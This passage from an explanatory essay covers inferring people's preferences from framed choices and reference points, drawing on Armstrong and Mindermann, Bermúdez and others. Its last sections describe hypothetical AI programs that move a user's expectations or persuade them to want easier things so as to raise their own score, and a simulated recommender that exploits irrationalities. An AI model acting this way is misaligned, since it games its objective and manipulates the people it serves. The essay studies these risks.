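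Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck looked instead at people whose choices don't depend on the frame. Suppose 40 of every 100 employees accept overtime after the first letter and 70 of every 100 accept it after the second. If everyone who accepts after the first letter would also accept after the second, 40 accept after either letter, 30 refuse after either, and 30 switch. Among the 70 consistent employees, 57 percent prefer overtime. To apply that figure to the other 30, the modeller has to know how the two groups differ. The employees who switch may be the ones who feel disappointment most, in which case the consistent employees are a poor guide to what those who switch want.

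All three approaches need someone to decide what counts as a mere frame. The wording of a letter is a plausible candidate, but a manager's promise is not. If "a $2,500 raise after a promise of $5,000" is a different outcome from "a $2,500 raise", an employee who responds differently to them isn't being inconsistent.

The blog post *Normative assumptions* makes this point with an example. People offer more for a product after hearing a high but irrelevant number, and nearly everyone calls this a bias. They would probably also offer more to a seller who compliments them than to one who insults them, which seems less clearly irrational. If the exchange is broadcast to the world, responding to the insult seems perfectly reasonable. The post concludes that "rationality is mainly a theory about what doesn't matter". By the same reasoning, an employee who expected 10 percent because a manager promised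 it has a stronger claim to have lost something than one who expected it because of a random number on a poster.

### Whether there is a preference underneath

The approaches so far mostly assume that a person has stable preferences underneath the effects of framing. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden challenged this assumption in 2016. They argued that many behavioural economists picture a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and try to "purify" the person's choices by removing the shell's errors.

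Their argument starts from the claim that purified preferences are the ones a person would have with full information, unlimited attention and complete self-control. These abilities help a person reason from desires, but they don't guarantee that the desires will be the same in every setting. Someone might want cake when cake is at the front of a cafeteria display and fruit when fruit is there, without making any error of reasoning. Similarly, perfect memory and flawless arithmetic would not determine whether the disappointed employee should compare the raise with last year's pay or with the manager's promise. If so, removing a person's errors may leave them with two preferences or none.

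Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reach a similar view of preferences by a different argument. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, so a program should try to learn the reasons. They also propose that an AI assistant should follow standards of good assistance that the people affected would agree on, instead of trying to satisfy one person's preferences. A good human assistant might tell the employee that the last 50 hours of overtime hardly seem worth it, and then let the employee decide.

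Purification can still work in some cases despite this criticism. The people who chose the worse combination of gambles had made an error they could recognise, and correcting it left a clear preference for more money. The criticism is strongest when a person can see all the facts and still find two comparisons reasonable, as with the raise.

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further and argues that some framing effects are rational. One description of an important decision often can't bring out all the reasons that matter. A person can respond to the different reasons that two descriptions bring out while knowing that both refer to the same thing. Bermúdez's best-known example is Agamemnon, who sees the sacrifice of his daughter both as murdering her and as obeying a goddess. In the employee's case, "5 percent more than last year" draws attention to what the money can buy, while "half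 of what we planned" draws attention to a broken commitment.

This is a good defence of the employee, but it is harder to apply to the choices with imagined gifts of 1,000 and 2,000, or to the disease problem. It is hard to think of a reason that someone would notice when reading "die" but miss when reading "saved". We also can't tell from Bermúdez's argument how many hours the employee should work. But it gives some support for having the program show the employee both descriptions before asking, because the answer would then reflect more of the employee's reasons.

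### What behaviour alone can't settle

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of data can make these arguments unnecessary. They divide a person into a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which contains all the person's skill and biases and turns any reward function into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and many different pairs of p and R produce the same behaviour.

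The table lists some pairs that would all produce the employee's 100 hours of overtime.

| What the employee values | How the employee chooses |
|---|---|
| Income, free time and not being disappointed | Picks the best option |
| Income and free time only | Exaggerates any shortfall by mistake |
| The opposite of everything in the first row | Always picks the worst option |
| Nothing at all | Follows fixed habits |

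Watching the employee in more situations doesn't help, because each planner can specify what to do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Even then, whatever the observer does to serve the person, the result is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

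Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't rule out the absurd-looking pairs in the last two rows by preferring simple explanations, as scientists usually do. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Any pair that fits has to contain enough information to generate the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. The pair in the last row needs only that description and a few extra lines, so it is one of the simplest available. The program for the third row is only slightly longer than the one for the first, because it just adds two minus signs. A sensible account of the employee also has to state the strength of each bias, so it is probably longer than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but don't prove it.

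In their supplemental appendix, Reck and Seibold prove a narrower result about reference points that is more troubling in practice, because both explanations of the behaviour are reasonable. In the overtime example, a dollar was worth 1 in itself and each dollar of shortfall took away another 1. But a dollar could instead be worth only 0.50 in itself, with the comparison to the expected raise adding 0.50 for each dollar above it and taking away 1.50 for each dollar below. An extra dollar is still worth 2 below the expected raise and 1 above it, so the employee works the same hours at any rate of pay. Yet if only consumption utility counts, the employee should stop after 50 hours in the first case and after about 8 in the second. A designer who has already decided to ignore felt losses still can't tell from behaviour how much overtime is best.

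### Added assumptions and other evidence

People judge each other's values and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and suggest that a program would need some too. For example, a designer could assume that people's regrets are accurate. If the employee later says, "I knew those extra hours were a bad idea," the program would treat the second 50 hours as a mistake. If the employee says, "I'm glad I got to the amount they promised me," it would treat the felt loss as part of what the employee wants.

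Asking people is useful, but *Normative assumptions* explains why it isn't a complete solution. People mislead others and themselves, and a designer who asks other people to label the misleading answers is still relying on human answers. People's judgements about what is rational can also change. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

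The other reply is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, a poker player with an excellent hand, deciding whether to match Bob's bet. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob is acting very confident. Alice may want to win money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and trust his confidence. She matches the bet in either case. If Alice were a computer program, a reader of her code could see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. The method depends on knowing what each part of the code stands for, which is much harder to establish for parts of a brain.

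Evidence of this kind could include measurements of the employee's stress on the day the raise is announced and a record of their mood over the next month. It could distinguish a real and lasting disappointment from one the employee wrongly predicted, but it could not show that a real disappointment ought to count. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that a description of how things are cannot establish how they ought to be without further assumptions.

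### Programs that can move the reference point

A program that has learned a reference point may also learn how to move it. An employer who wants more overtime could have the program hint at a 10 percent raise, and then give only 5 percent. In the example, the hint would get the employee to work 100 hours instead of 50, at the ordinary hourly rate, and leave them $375 worse off.

A program that is trying to help could similarly improve its score by making the employee expect less, if felt gains count as well as felt losses. With the second set of numbers above, once the raise is above expectations, each further dollar taken off the expected raise adds 0.50 to the employee's welfare, without limit. The program could then report that the employee was doing very well on an unchanged salary.

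Armstrong and Mindermann show why a program might try to change a person's wants even if it assigns a low probability to the new ones being genuine. Suppose that serving the employee's present wants scores 100. Persuading the employee to want something easier scores 1,000 if the new wants are genuine and 60 if they aren't. If the program assigns a 5 percent probability to the new wants being genuine, persuasion scores 107 on average, so the program chooses it.

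Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that what a program learns first also matters. A program that has learned only what people value has to offer them something they value to influence them, whereas one that has learned only their irrationalities can influence them without offering anything in return.

They illustrate this with a simulated video service that picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day. Each video has five features that match the user's preferences to some degree and five that exploit irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. The closer the match on all ten, the more likely the user is to watch to the end. Only the first five affect how much the user benefits, and a score of 0 means the user would have been equally well off doing something else.

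| Recommender | Videos watched to the end | Average benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Knows everything and maximises viewing | 77% | −2.4 |
| Picks the video the user would most prefer | 46% | About +3 |

Gorman and Armstrong also tested recommenders that maximised viewing but began with partial information about the user. One started with only the user's preferences and another with only the user's irrationalities. They were equally good at getting videos watched, but the first did less harm. As they learned the rest from the user's behaviour, both moved towards −2.4. Armstrong (2022), in *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases*, concludes that programs should learn preferences labelled as preferences, rather than biases labelled as biases.

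The simulation supports that advice only if the labels are right, since Gorman and Armstrong decided in advance which features had no value to the user. Whether a reference point has value to the user is in dispute. Ignoring reference points isn't safe either, because a program that does so will misinterpret the choices from which it infers people's values. The large difference in the table comes from the recommender's objective. A program designed to get people to watch videos will eventually learn to exploit them, whichever facts it starts with.

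A designer could let the program use the reference point to interpret past choices, but judge the program's own actions against what the employee expected before it intervened. The program would then gain nothing by lowering the employee's expectations. However, this rule also penalises honesty. Suppose felt losses count and the program warns the employee that the raise will be 5 percent. The employee would stop at 50 hours and be $375 better off for the warning, but the rule would score it as a loss of $875, because the employee would still be $1,250 short of the old expectation. The designer could avoid this by making an exception for accurate information.
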